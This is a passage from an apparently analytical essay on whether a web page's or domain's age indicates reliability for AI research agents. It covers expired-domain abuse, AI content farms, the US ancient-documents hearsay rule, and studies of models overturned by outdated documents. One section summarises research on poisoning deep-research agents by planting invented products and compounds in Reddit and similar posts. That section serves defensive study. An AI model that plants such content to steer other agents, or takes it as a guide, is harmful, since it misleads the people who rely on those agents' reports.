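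*CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines two public lists of websites with poor records of accuracy, for a total of 2,672 domains. Half of these mix factual reporting with biased or misleading content, and most of the rest are listed as fake, conspiracy-minded or generally unreliable. The 2,325 domains with available registration dates were between 0.9 and 31.6 years old, with a median age of 14.0. Loth and colleagues conclude that age is not a strong sign of misinformation.

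That conclusion needs a comparison that the dataset can't provide, because it contains almost no reliable sites. By Bayes' rule, learning that a site is at least 14 years old multiplies the odds that it is reliable by

P(at least 14 years old | reliable) / P(at least 14 years old | unreliable).

This is called a likelihood ratio. CRED-1 supplies only the denominator, which is about 0.5. The table shows how the ratio depends on the missing numerator.

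| Share of reliable sites at least 14 years old (assumed) | Factor if a site is at least 14 | Factor if a site is younger |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The share of reliable sites that pass a 14-year threshold cannot exceed one, so passing it can at most double the odds that a site is reliable. This limit holds whatever the ages of reliable sites, provided that CRED-1 is representative of the unreliable sites an agent will encounter. Falling below the threshold could be much stronger evidence that a site is unreliable, but only if nearly all reliable sites are above it.

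CRED-1 probably overstates the typical age of unreliable sites. One of its two sources, which supplied 825 of the domains, dates from 2016. Loth and colleagues used data from early 2026, so any of those domains that had stayed registered throughout was at least nine years old by then, even if it was new when it first misled people. Raters also need time to notice a site, so the newest ones are missing. The median age of the misleading sites that an agent finds today may be well below 14 years, especially now that a model can fill a new site with content in an afternoon.

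Even so, there is good reason to expect age to work better against phishing than against misinformation. In the formula from the first section, survival is informative when people remove bad sites faster than good ones. Security companies find and block phishing sites, and a blocked domain is of little further use to the attacker. Hardly anyone removes a site for publishing falsehoods. When Loth and colleagues checked their 2,672 domains against Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about malware and phishing, it flagged only two.

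Owners of misleading news sites also have more reason to keep renewing their domains than phishers do, because a news site gains regular readers and links as it ages, while a phishing site needs to deceive its victims only once. Loth and colleagues nevertheless count age in their own credibility score, where it adds at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A site gets the full amount at twenty years, so the typical site on the list gets 0.035.

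### Buying an old address

Anyone can buy an old domain. When an owner stops paying for one, the registry eventually releases it, and specialist services compete to register it within moments. The security company Infoblox counted about 50,400 such re-registrations a day under generic endings in the first half of 2026, and about 65,000 a day when it included country endings. Re-registrations made up about a fifth of all new registrations, and almost a quarter of those under .com. Some auction sites let buyers filter expiring domains by age and by the traffic they used to attract.

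A re-registered domain can inherit search rankings, visitors and incoming links. Software that scores addresses by their history may also rate it safer than a new domain. Infoblox describes a domain that once delivered content for a marketing service. The domain expired after a larger company bought the business, but major media websites still linked to it. The links returned nothing for years, until an attacker registered the domain in February 2026 and began sending those sites' visitors to malware.

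Many buyers of expired domains are harmless. Some are investors who hope to resell the name, and others are security researchers who want to keep it from criminals. Infoblox tried to find out what buyers do with the domains but could not tell reliably, because an investor's holding page can look much like an ordinary site that is not yet ready. So nobody knows whether a re-registered domain is more or less likely to be malicious than one registered for the first time.

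Cambridge Analytica's former website has been used to publish new content. The data firm closed in 2018, after newspapers revealed that it had taken the Facebook data of tens of millions of people without their consent. Tactical Tech's *investigating compromised websites* recounts how staff at that non-profit learned in summer 2023 that the deactivated site was apparently back online, with visible additions and edits.

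By July 2026, new owners had renamed Cambridge Analytica's old website CA Privacy Watch and were using AI to fill it with articles. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm*, found extensive plagiarism and at least one invented writer. Most of the articles are about data, privacy and AI, as a visitor would expect from the name. An agent looking for sources on data protection could easily take the site for an established one.

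Google prohibits "expired domain abuse", which it defines as buying an expired domain and using it mainly to manipulate search rankings by hosting content of little or no value to users. Its examples are affiliate marketing on a former government site, medical products sold on a former medical charity's site, and casino pages on a former primary school's site. Sites that break the rule may rank lower or disappear from the results. The subject changes abruptly in all three examples, and the rule is probably harder to enforce when a buyer keeps to the old subject. It also does not protect an agent that uses a different search engine.

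### Sites that change without expiring

Some buyers take over whole publications that are still running. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigates Brown Brothers Media, a company that bought legitimate news sites and turned them into AI content farms. The owners claimed 50 million page views a month. According to *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the purchases ranged from established news sites to small hobby blogs, and the network published invented first-hand accounts under the names of writers who did not exist.

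Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in a follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, that the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, less than two weeks after the investigation appeared. The reporting brought some exposure and correction in this case, but it took months of work. An agent that read one of these sites the week before would have found an old domain, a familiar name and no sign that the registration had lapsed.

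A well-known site can also change how it produces its articles. In October 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) reported that one person was writing more than 50 stories a day for Quartz, a business news site launched in 2012. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes for each story. The articles may still be accurate, but readers can't infer much about them from their experience of Quartz in its early years.

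In other cases the owner does not know the new content is there. Large organisations often set up separate sites on subdomains, such as events.nsv.nvidia.com, and forget about them. According to 404 Media's *Why Was Nvidia Hosting Blogs About 'Brazilian Facesitting Fart Games'?*, a spam operation posted more than 62,000 AI-generated articles on that subdomain, which Nvidia seemed to have abandoned. The same operation had pages on sites belonging to Stanford, the American Council on Education and the broadcaster NPR, and on a subdomain of vaccines.gov. NPR's subdomain appeared to be left over from a 2014 project.

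Many of the articles answered everyday questions, such as where to find a beauty salon, and some recommended businesses that did not exist. One person who searched DuckDuckGo for cat cafés in Portland found the Nvidia subdomain among the top results. Google's AI-written search summary called one café, which the same operation had invented, "a popular destination for cat lovers". The claim remained in the summary after the page that seems to have supplied it, on a University of California site, had been taken offline.

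Nvidia's subdomain went offline less than two hours after 404 Media asked about it, which suggests that the pages lasted because nobody at Nvidia was checking them, just as the hoaxes lasted on neglected Wikipedia articles. The case is also a reason not to trust .gov and .edu addresses automatically, even though Visokay and colleagues found much less AI text there than on .com domains.

### User posts in research agents' reports

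Old sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia exist to publish new text from strangers, so nobody has to buy or hijack them to add it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* measured how much research agents rely on eight such platforms. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to five agents. They could see every page the three open-source agents retrieved, but only the pages the two commercial agents cited.

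| Agent | What was counted | Total | Share from user-content platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | Pages retrieved | 2,200 | 16.7% |
| STORM | Pages retrieved | 5,007 | 18.7% |
| OmniThink | Pages retrieved | 1,043 | 23.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Citations | 5,157 | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Citations | 748 | 0.4% |

Reddit supplied more than half of the user content that each open agent retrieved. The shares would probably be lower for an ordinary mix of questions, because the researchers chose topics on which people often seek advice from other users, such as restaurants, dating apps and how to cancel a subscription. On health topics with plenty of official sources, little user content came up repeatedly. The very low figure for OpenAI's agent shows that agents can avoid relying heavily on these platforms, though that agent may have read user posts that it did not cite.

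The same few pages appear in answers to many differently worded questions. One product-comparison video appeared in OmniThink's results for 11 separate questions. The risk is that anyone who can add text to such a page can reach many readers at once. The researchers simulated such additions without changing the live web. When an altered page reached one of the open agents, between 38% and 51% of the resulting reports mentioned the product or business the researchers had invented.

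In another test with 460 questions about medical supplements, one agent's reports mentioned a non-existent compound 10% of the time. The researchers ran this test after moderators of a Reddit community about supplements said people were already trying this kind of manipulation.

The study shows that new text can reach an agent through a page that search engines already favour. An age filter based on the site would not stop this, since all eight platforms are more than eight years old. The study did not test whether the age of these platforms helps their pages rank, so it is not direct evidence about site age.

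Blocking the eight platforms would keep out new content posted on them, but also the first-hand experience people share there. When the researchers blocked them in Co-STORM, the number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because it did not search for replacements. A language model's rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that such ratings mostly reflect how well the agent writes, so they may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. Blocking the platforms also does not exclude smaller forums or hijacked sites.

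A more selective option is to apply a waiting period to each comment instead of to the whole site. Reddit dates each comment, so an agent could ignore any from the past few weeks to give moderators time to act. But the three open agents treat all the text from one address as a single source, so they would first have to separate the comments. The study also did not measure how long moderators take to remove planted posts, so the right waiting period is unknown.

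Even the age of an individual comment can mislead. Google's AI search summaries once included advice to add glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Both the site and the comment would have passed almost any age filter. The joke had stayed online because readers understood it was a joke and nobody had a reason to remove it.

### Restarting the clock

One possible fix is to count a site's age from its last change of owner or content. This is straightforward when an expired domain is re-registered, because the registry gives it a new creation date while the date of the first crawl stays the same. An agent that finds archived copies from 2012 and a creation date of 2024 can infer that the domain lapsed, and should use the later date. Google has had the data to do this, since its leaked documentation includes fields for when a domain was last created and when it last expired,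 but the documentation does not show how Google used them.

Infoblox's explanation of its count shows where this check fails. Many country registries do not publish creation dates. A domain that changes hands before the registry deletes it usually keeps its original date, so the date would not reveal the sale of a running news site. Privacy services often hide the owner's name, and a move to a different registrar does not prove that the owner changed.

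The table applies four possible starting dates to the cases above. "Yes" means that the clock would restart when the new content arrived.

| Case | First crawl of the site | Latest registration | Last change of owner | First independent copy of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain with a new owner | No | Yes, if the registry publishes the date | Yes | Yes |
| News site sold while still running | No | No | Yes, if the sale is public | Yes |
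| Forgotten subdomain taken over by spammers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Same owner, new way of producing articles | No | No | No | Yes |
| New comment on an old forum | No | No | No | Yes |

Ownership data would help with the first two cases at most, and it would also raise false alarms. A company that let its domain lapse by mistake and then recovered it would look like a new owner, and so would a security firm that recovered it for the company.

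These errors would do little lasting harm if the agent gave most of the credit for age in the first few years, as suggested in the first section. An honest buyer would recover most of the lost credit within five years. *The Washington Post*, which Jeff Bezos bought in 2013, would lose almost nothing.

Resetting a site's age when its content changes is harder, because an active news site changes every day. Its age would always be close to zero unless the agent counted only large changes, such as a new subject, a new set of writers or a sudden jump in output. An agent could look for these by comparing archived copies of the site from different years. That would catch the pages about cat cafés on an Nvidia subdomain, and perhaps the writer with 50 stories a day. It might well miss CA Privacy Watch, whose owners mostly kept to related subjects, or a news site whose new owner continued to publish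 news.

Only the date of the first independent copy of the specific article or comment works for every row of the table. Some old texts would look new because no archive had saved them, but that is the safer mistake for keeping out recent fabrications. An agent using this check relies on the document's date, supported by independent evidence, instead of the site's age.

The agent would still learn from the site's history whose record it was relying on. If a newspaper's staff have been careful for twenty years, that is a reason to trust what they published yesterday, but not to trust a stranger who bought the site's address last month.

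## The American rule on ancient documents

From 1975 to 2017, American federal courts accepted age as a reason to trust a document. If a document was genuine and at least 20 years old, a party could use its statements as evidence that they were true. The committee responsible for the rule then restricted it because it expected parties to offer large numbers of old emails and web pages as evidence. A designer considering an age filter for a research agent faces a similar choice and can read the reasons and objections the committee published.

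### Hearsay and the two rules

Suppose a former factory worker sues over a lung disease, and his lawyer produces a 1962 letter in which a manager wrote that dust was making the men ill. The letter is hearsay if the lawyer uses it to prove that the dust made people ill, because hearsay is a statement from outside the trial that a party offers to prove what it asserts. The letter is not hearsay if the lawyer uses it only to show that the manager knew of a possible danger.

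Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. A witness's testimony depends on perception, memory and narration, according to the official notes in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). A lawyer can test all three by questioning the witness, which isn't possible when the evidence is a letter.

The worker's lawyer therefore has to show that the letter is genuine (authentication) and find an exception to the hearsay rule. A document's age helped with both tasks, under separate rules.

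Under Rule 901(b)(8), as printed in the United States Code's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), a party can authenticate a document by showing that it is at least 20 years old, that its condition raises no suspicion, and that it was in a place where a genuine one would probably be. The textbook chapter *§ 28.08 Ancient Documents* describes a 2006 case about wartime records in which an expert who had worked extensively in the archives testified that there was no suspicion about the documents.

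Rule 803(16), the hearsay exception, admitted a statement in any document at least 20 years old once a party had shown that the document was genuine. Nicolas (2015), in *Amending the Ancient Documents Hearsay Exception*, points out that the party could show this by any accepted method. Earlier judge-made law had applied the exception only to documents that also met the conditions about appearance and storage. The federal rule dropped those conditions, so a genuine document had only to be old enough.

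English and American judges at first asked only whether a document was "ancient", but found this too vague. They then required it to be at least 40 years old, and in the mid-1700s lowered this to 30. The federal rules reduced the period to 20 years, though according to the official notes any period would be arbitrary.

### Why age was supposed to help

One argument for the rule was necessity, since after several decades the people who wrote a document have often died and the company that employed them may have closed. This is a reason to accept weaker evidence when nothing better exists, but it does not make the evidence stronger.

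Another argument was that old documents are unlikely to be fraudulent. Someone hoping to win a lawsuit with a false letter would have had to plant it 20 years in advance, an idea that the law professor Roger Park called "so fanciful as not to be worth considering". Similarly, a manager who wrote about dust in 1962 could not have slanted his account to suit a lawsuit that nobody yet expected.

This argument rules out only one motive, and the manager might instead have wanted to mislead a customer or a safety inspector. The lawyer Richard Walinski objected that the exception applied whether the author meant to record fact or fiction, or wrote out of malice. The argument also works only if the date is real, and a forger can make a new document look old. For electronic records, according to the official notes, appearance matters less and the place of storage matters more.

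Some lawyers also argued that because paper takes up space, anyone who kept a document for decades probably thought it was important. The committee accepted that courts had presumed this about paper, but noted that people now keep electronic files because storage is cheap. But one lawyer, Christopher Paulos, argued that since anyone can delete a file with one click, a file that survives for 20 years is probably reliable.

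By the odds formula in the first section, Paulos would be right only if people deleted false files faster than true ones. That is unlikely, because hardly anyone checks an old mailbox for accuracy.

### The proposal to abolish the exception

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers, proposes changes to these rules. Its official reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, raised the problem of electronic records in 2014. The members agreed that the exception could let in archived web pages, personal emails and social media posts, but disagreed about whether to wait until this happened before changing the rule. In April 2015 they voted to abolish the exception, and the proposal went out for public comment that August.

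Sessions (2016), who chaired the committee, reasons in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a document "does not magically become reliable" on the day it turns 20. Capra had made the same point by noting that a court would exclude a document one day short of 20 years old and admit it the next day. According to Sessions, people had tolerated this flaw because lawyers seldom used the exception and usually had no other evidence when they did.

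Electronic storage threatened to make a rarely used exception common. Terabytes of emails, web pages and text messages from the 1990s onwards would soon begin to reach 20 years old. Jonathan Redgrave, a lawyer who specialises in electronic records, told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Public Hearing on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016) that there was too much of this material to wait and see whether a problem arose.

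The New York City bar association replied that no such problem had yet arisen. The committee answered that published court decisions would be unlikely to show one. Once a party had authenticated an old document, the other side could not make a hearsay objection, so the judge had nothing to rule on. This is a fair point, but it also means that the flood of old electronic records was a prediction, and nobody had measured how often lawyers used them.

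Nicolas thought the committee had exaggerated how much the exception admitted. Capra had warned that it would cover every outrageous statement in an old copy of the tabloid *National Enquirer*. But the author of a statement must have observed the events personally, and most courts required a separate exception for anything the author had heard from someone else. A tabloid story that quotes an unnamed source on what a politician said would fail this test, however old it was.

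A research agent could use the same test, because many web pages repeat what other pages say. A 20-year-old article that quotes an unnamed source is old evidence that somebody made a claim. To judge whether the claim is true, the agent would need to find out who observed the event.

### Objections from people with no other proof

More than 200 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and only about five supported abolishing the exception. The response was partly organised, since 13 comments used one of three shared texts. Many comments came from lawyers whose clients benefited from the exception. But commenters also described specific cases in which old documents were the only proof.

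The most common example was asbestos, which can cause cancer decades after a person breathes it in. One lawyer put the delay at 40 to 80 years. To win, a victim may have to show what a manufacturer knew in the 1940s or 1950s, and often the only evidence is a memo whose author is dead. Lawyers for people abused as children described a similar reliance on the internal records of churches and other institutions, which they used to show that officials had known about an abuser and how they had responded.

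Defendants sometimes needed old documents too. The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America pointed out that a congregation might have to prove it bought insurance decades ago, and asked who could now testify about a letter from 1972. Nicolas found that parties in federal court had used the exception most often in cases about Nazi-era wrongdoing, such as attempts to strip former collaborators of American citizenship or to recover stolen property.

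The committee had expected reliable old documents to qualify under other exceptions. One covers business records but usually requires a witness who can explain how the company kept them. Another, the residual exception, covers statements that a party can show to be trustworthy. Lawyers replied that judges rarely applied the residual exception and that it would require a separate argument for each statement, which their clients could not always afford.

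### The 1998 compromise

In April 2016 the committee gave up on abolition and looked for a narrower change. It rejected an exception for paper only, because people print electronic files and scan old paper. It also decided against requiring proof that each document was reliable or necessary, which would have created the costs that the lawyers had complained about.

Several commenters had suggested a fixed date, such as 1990, 1996 or 2000, and the committee chose 1 January 1998. The new rule admits only statements in documents from before that date. It took effect on 1 December 2017, according to the amendment history in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2021).

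The change made almost no difference on the day it took effect. The old rule would have admitted documents dated up to 1 December 1997, and the new one admitted those plus documents from one more month. But the new rule stopped the limit from moving forward each day.

Under the committee's note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016), the relevant date for a copied or changed document is when someone recorded the statement. A 1995 letter that a lawyer scans in 2020 still counts as a document from 1995, but the exception does not cover a paragraph someone added in 2005.

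The change applies only in federal courts. In 2015, Nicolas found that 49 of the 50 states had some form of the exception, and that about a third of those used a threshold of 30 years.

### Genuine documents and true statements

The amendment did not change the rule on authentication. A lawyer can still use a document's age to help show that it is genuine, even if it dates from after 1997. The committee objected to treating a genuine document as reliable evidence merely because it was old.

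The same package of amendments made it easier to authenticate electronic evidence. Instead of testifying in court, an expert can now certify in writing that a copied file is identical to the original, usually by comparing their hashes. The committee warns in its note that such a certificate does not make the contents reliable. If an expert certifies a spreadsheet, for example, the court knows that it came from a particular computer, but the figures in it may still be wrong. The same limit applies to the archived copies and signed timestamps that an agent might use to date a web page.

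### Rolling limits and fixed dates

The old exception was a rolling limit. If the minimum age is L years, a court or agent working at time T admits any document dated

T − L or earlier.

If unreliable documents start to appear in large numbers at time F, the first of them meets an age limit of L at F + L, and more follow every day after that. A longer limit only postpones this. Nicolas suggested returning to a 30-year limit, which would have kept out documents written in 1998 until 2028. He called this a stopgap that would give the committee another decade to study the problem.

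The table compares the two court rules with the rule of an imaginary agent that accepts only web pages at least five years old. Each entry is the date of the newest material the rule would admit.

| Date of trial or search | Old 20-year rule | Rule since 2017 | Five-year limit for web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | December 1997 | December 1997 | December 2012 |
| December 2026 | December 2006 | December 1997 | December 2021 |
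| December 2032 | December 2012 | December 1997 | December 2027 |
| December 2042 | December 2022 | December 1997 | December 2037 |

The five-year limit now excludes everything published since the release of ChatGPT, much as the November 2022 cut-off does. It would start to admit those pages at the end of November 2027, and by 2032 it would admit five years of them.

A rolling limit can still work if people find and remove bad material during the wait, as they do with malicious software packages. But an email can sit on a forgotten computer for 20 years without anyone checking it, and only a fixed date permanently keeps out large volumes of such material.

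The disadvantage of a fixed date is that documents no longer come under the exception as they age. If a worker was exposed to a toxic chemical in 2005 and falls ill in 2045, the company's memos from 2005 will be 40 years old, but the exception will not cover them. The committee expected reliable electronic records from this period to survive, and witnesses who could explain them to be easier to find. Some of the lawyers who objected were less optimistic because they had seen companies destroy incriminating documents. Most of the cases that would test the committee's prediction are still decades away.

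Courts can still admit documents written after the fixed date, but those documents need further support. A party can use a memo from 2005, for example, if it qualifies as a business record or if there is other evidence that it is trustworthy. The committee's note says that judges should not infer from the change that 20-year-old documents are unreliable as a class.

An agent could apply a cut-off date in the same way, considering older pages without further conditions and accepting a newer page only with independent confirmation or good evidence about its author. In court, though, the other side can present evidence against an admitted document, and the jury decides how much weight the document deserves. An agent usually has no opponent to do this, so it would have to look for contrary evidence itself, even when a page is older than the cut-off.

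## When outdated sources overturn correct answers

An age filter that keeps out recent falsehoods also raises the share of stale documents among the pages an agent reads. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the decision that for forty years had required courts to defer to federal agencies in many disputes. A legal guide from 2015 may be genuine and carefully written, but its advice on this point is now wrong. It can mislead an agent even if the agent's language model was trained on text about the 2024 ruling.

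### The effect of one outdated document

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often an outdated document overturns a model's correct answer. They collected 317 reversals from official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each has a question, the former answer, the current answer and a document supporting each answer. They first asked a model each question with no document, to exclude questions it would have got wrong anyway. If the model was right, they asked again with the outdated document in the prompt, and counted the answer as overturned if it was no longer clearly right.

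The "document" was a single line giving a year and the former recommendation. A real page would contain more clues to its age, but also more arguments for the old advice.

The researchers tested two small models on the medical questions, varying the document's label and the instruction that came with it. The instruction was to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

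| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: answers overturned (of 53) | Qwen2.5-7B: answers overturned (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Year only, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| Year and the label "most current", no instruction | 34% | 61% |
| Year only, instruction to follow the document | 66% | 75% |
| Year, label and instruction | 66% | 76% |

Developers have a reason to give such an instruction, since retrieval is often meant to correct a model's outdated knowledge. But when the document was the outdated one, the instruction roughly doubled the damage.

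The next table shows the results in all four fields with both the label and the instruction.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models were no safer overall. Outside medicine, the outdated document still overturned 15% to 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 29% to 44% of Qwen2.5-7B's when there was neither a label nor an instruction.

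These four models date from 2024, but the much newer GPT-5.5 did no better in medicine, where it lost 74 of its 83 correct answers. It lost 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues do not say which prompt GPT-5.5 received, though the context suggests it was the one with an instruction to follow the document. If so, the 74 losses show how far the model will obey an instruction, and it might lose far fewer answers to an ordinary search result.

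### How reliable retrieval must be

Models also follow correct documents. Given the current document and the same instruction, Qwen2.5-7B answered 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, including 35 of the 36 it had got wrong on its own. The benefit of retrieval therefore depends on how often it supplies the current document. The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how often it must do so for retrieval to help.

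Qwen2.5-7B answered 51 questions correctly with no document. With the outdated document it would get about 12, assuming that it kept getting the other 36 wrong. If retrieval supplies the current document with probability p and the outdated one otherwise, the expected number of correct answers is

86p + 12(1 − p).

This exceeds 51 only if p is above 39/74, or 53%. GPT-5.5 has much less to gain, because it starts with 83 correct answers. If the current document raised that to 87 and the outdated one lowered it to 9, p would have to be above 74/78, or 95%. A source that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one, at least when the strong model is told to trust it.

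An agent can't simply rely on its model's memory instead. Ahmed and colleagues found that, when given no documents, 12 models did almost perfectly on old medical reversals but worse on recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 87% and GPT-4o from 100% to 76%.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they tested models on 721 questions about differences between successive editions of clinical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Accuracy declined steadily for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the models' training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training data because fewer texts have cited them yet. Search tools only partly helped, and their effect ranged from a 3% loss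 of accuracy to a 14% gain.

### Outdated and current passages together

Research agents read many pages, so a stale document will often appear beside a current one. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this case with questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Each model received today's date, the date of every passage, and an instruction to prioritise the most current information.

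The table compares prompts that contained the current passage and two irrelevant ones with prompts that also contained the outdated passage. In the remaining cases the model did not commit to an answer.

| Model | Current passage only: right | Current passage only: wrong | Outdated passage added: right | Outdated passage added: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 4% | 81% | 15% |
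| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 5% | 69% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 4% | 54% | 20% |

Irrelevant passages did much less harm than outdated ones. Raising the number of irrelevant passages from two to six lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by less than half a point, while one outdated passage lowered it by 12 points.

The order of the passages also affected accuracy, in opposite directions for different models. Llama-3.1-70B answered 88% of questions correctly with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% correctly with the newest first and 62% with the oldest first. A designer therefore could not fix the problem by choosing one order for every model.

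Models did worst when the search found only the outdated passage, often giving a confident wrong answer. When it found neither the outdated nor the current passage, they were more likely to respond "I don't know". An agent with a cut-off date would find only outdated passages about any fact that had changed after that date.

The outdated passages in this test were earlier versions of the same articles, so they closely resembled the current ones. Outdated pages on the open web vary more, which could make them easier to recognise. All three models are from 2024, and newer ones may handle conflicting passages better.

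### Dates and expiry dates

A model would avoid most of these errors if it could tell from a document's date that the advice had lapsed. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models could do this, using 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old advice stopped applying. They gave each model the same document and question twice, changing only whether the question was dated before or after the advice changed. The model had to choose between the former answer and the current one, and it should have switched to the current one for the later date.

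The researchers scored each model by the percentage of the time it gave the former answer for dates before the change, minus the percentage for dates after it. A perfect score is 100, and a model that ignored the date would score 0. In two other versions, the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
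| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The low scores in the first column may reflect missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning about time. A recommendation from 2015 may still hold in 2026, and the prompt didn't show whether it did, so the model had to know from its training when the advice had changed. Once the prompt gave the expiry date, the model only had to compare two dates, and the large models did this almost perfectly. Tests of the models' internal workings support this explanation because the components that carried the effect also helped with ordinary date comparisons and with judging whether a number passed a threshold.

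An agent's harder task is therefore to find out whether a document has been superseded, and asking the model is not a reliable way to do it. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to label the medical recommendations, it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Although it identified all the outdated recommendations, it still got 35 of 53 questions wrong in the separate test that instructed it to follow the document.

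A better method is to search for a replacement, such as a later edition of a guideline, an amendment to a law or a notice that a software feature has been withdrawn. An operator with its own search index could link documents to their replacements in advance. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (Dai, Rao et al., 2026) describes several designs that do this. VersionRAG and EraRAG, for example, keep a graph of a document's versions and update it as new ones arrive. This method suits publishers that announce replacements, as courts and guideline bodies usually do, but most web pages go out of date without any announcement.

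### Ranking newer documents first

Where expiry dates are missing, a system can at least rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker on a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question. It scored document d for question q as

s(d, q) = 0.5 × similarity(d, q) + 0.5 × r(d) + 0.1 × u(d).

Similarity measures how closely the document's meaning matches the question. The recency term r runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term, u, is 1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing earlier advice and 0 otherwise.

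The table gives the share of answers that went wrong with ordinary similarity search and then with the reranker.

| Field and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64% → 54% | 67% → 66% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% → 61% | 75% → 71% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 61% → 56% | 60% → 57% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% → 53% | 49% → 51% |

With correct dates, the reranker lowered the share by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but more than half the answers were still wrong. Without dates, it made little difference. With incorrect dates, it never selected the current document in any field, which was worse than ignoring dates. For example, if two documents both have a similarity of 0.8 to the question, but false dates give the outdated one an r of 1 and the current one an r of 0.2, the formula gives the outdated document a score of 0.9 and the current one 0.5.

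Favouring new documents can push out older ones that are still current, even when the dates are right. In the mock search engine that Ouyang and colleagues built, an ordinary keyword search put a current document in the top five for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Adding a penalty for age cut the outdated share to 50%, but also cut the current share to 70%. The penalty presumably lowered the ranking of articles that hadn't needed changes for a while.

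New documents can also contain old claims. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined 52,177 answers on the programming site that had attracted a comment with a word such as "obsolete" or "deprecated". In 58.4% of cases, the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so the advice was probably already out of date when posted. The sample includes only flagged answers, so it can't show how common obsolete advice is among new answers, and a manual check found that a quarter of the comments did not identify a truly obsolete answer. Still, a recent date doesn't guarantee current information, so language models that favour recent documents can rely on outdated claims.

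Only 20.5% of the obsolete answers ever received an update. For the rest, the comment may be the only warning on the page, and an agent that discards comments would miss it.

### How fast knowledge ages

Using old sources does more harm in subjects that change quickly. Medicine has the best data, because researchers have tracked reviews and guidelines from publication until they needed replacing. The table includes recommendations from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England.

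| Source | Sign that it was out of date | Time until half were out of date |
|---|---|---|
| NICE advice on COVID-19 drugs | Update or withdrawal | 335 days |
| All NICE advice on COVID-19 | Update or withdrawal | 739 days |
| Ordinary NICE guidelines | End of the guideline's useful life | 5 years |
| Systematic reviews | Important new evidence | 5.5 years |
| US government guidelines | New evidence and expert judgement | 5.8 years |

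The NICE figures come from *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024). The figures for reviews, which combine the results of many studies, come from *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), and the figures for the US guidelines come from *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*.

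If sources go out of date at a constant rate k, half are out of date after ln(2)/k. A half-life of 5.5 years therefore gives a k of about 0.126 a year, so about 22% of reviews should be out of date within two years. The study found 23%. A constant rate fits the US guidelines much less well. It predicts that 10% would be out of date after about eleven months, but this took 3.6 years. There were only 17 guidelines, but the pattern suggests that they became more likely to expire as they aged, the opposite of the Lindy effect.

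For 7% of the systematic reviews, important new evidence had appeared before the review was published. 4% of the reviews went out of date within a year of their last search for studies, compared with 15% within a year of publication. An agent should therefore measure a review's age from the date of its last search, which most reviews state.

Within medicine, reviews of cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews. Software can change even faster. Zhang and colleagues cite an average of 115 changes a month to Android's programming interfaces. But old answers can remain useful to anyone still running the old version, so an agent needs to know which version the user has.

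### Out of date does not always mean wrong

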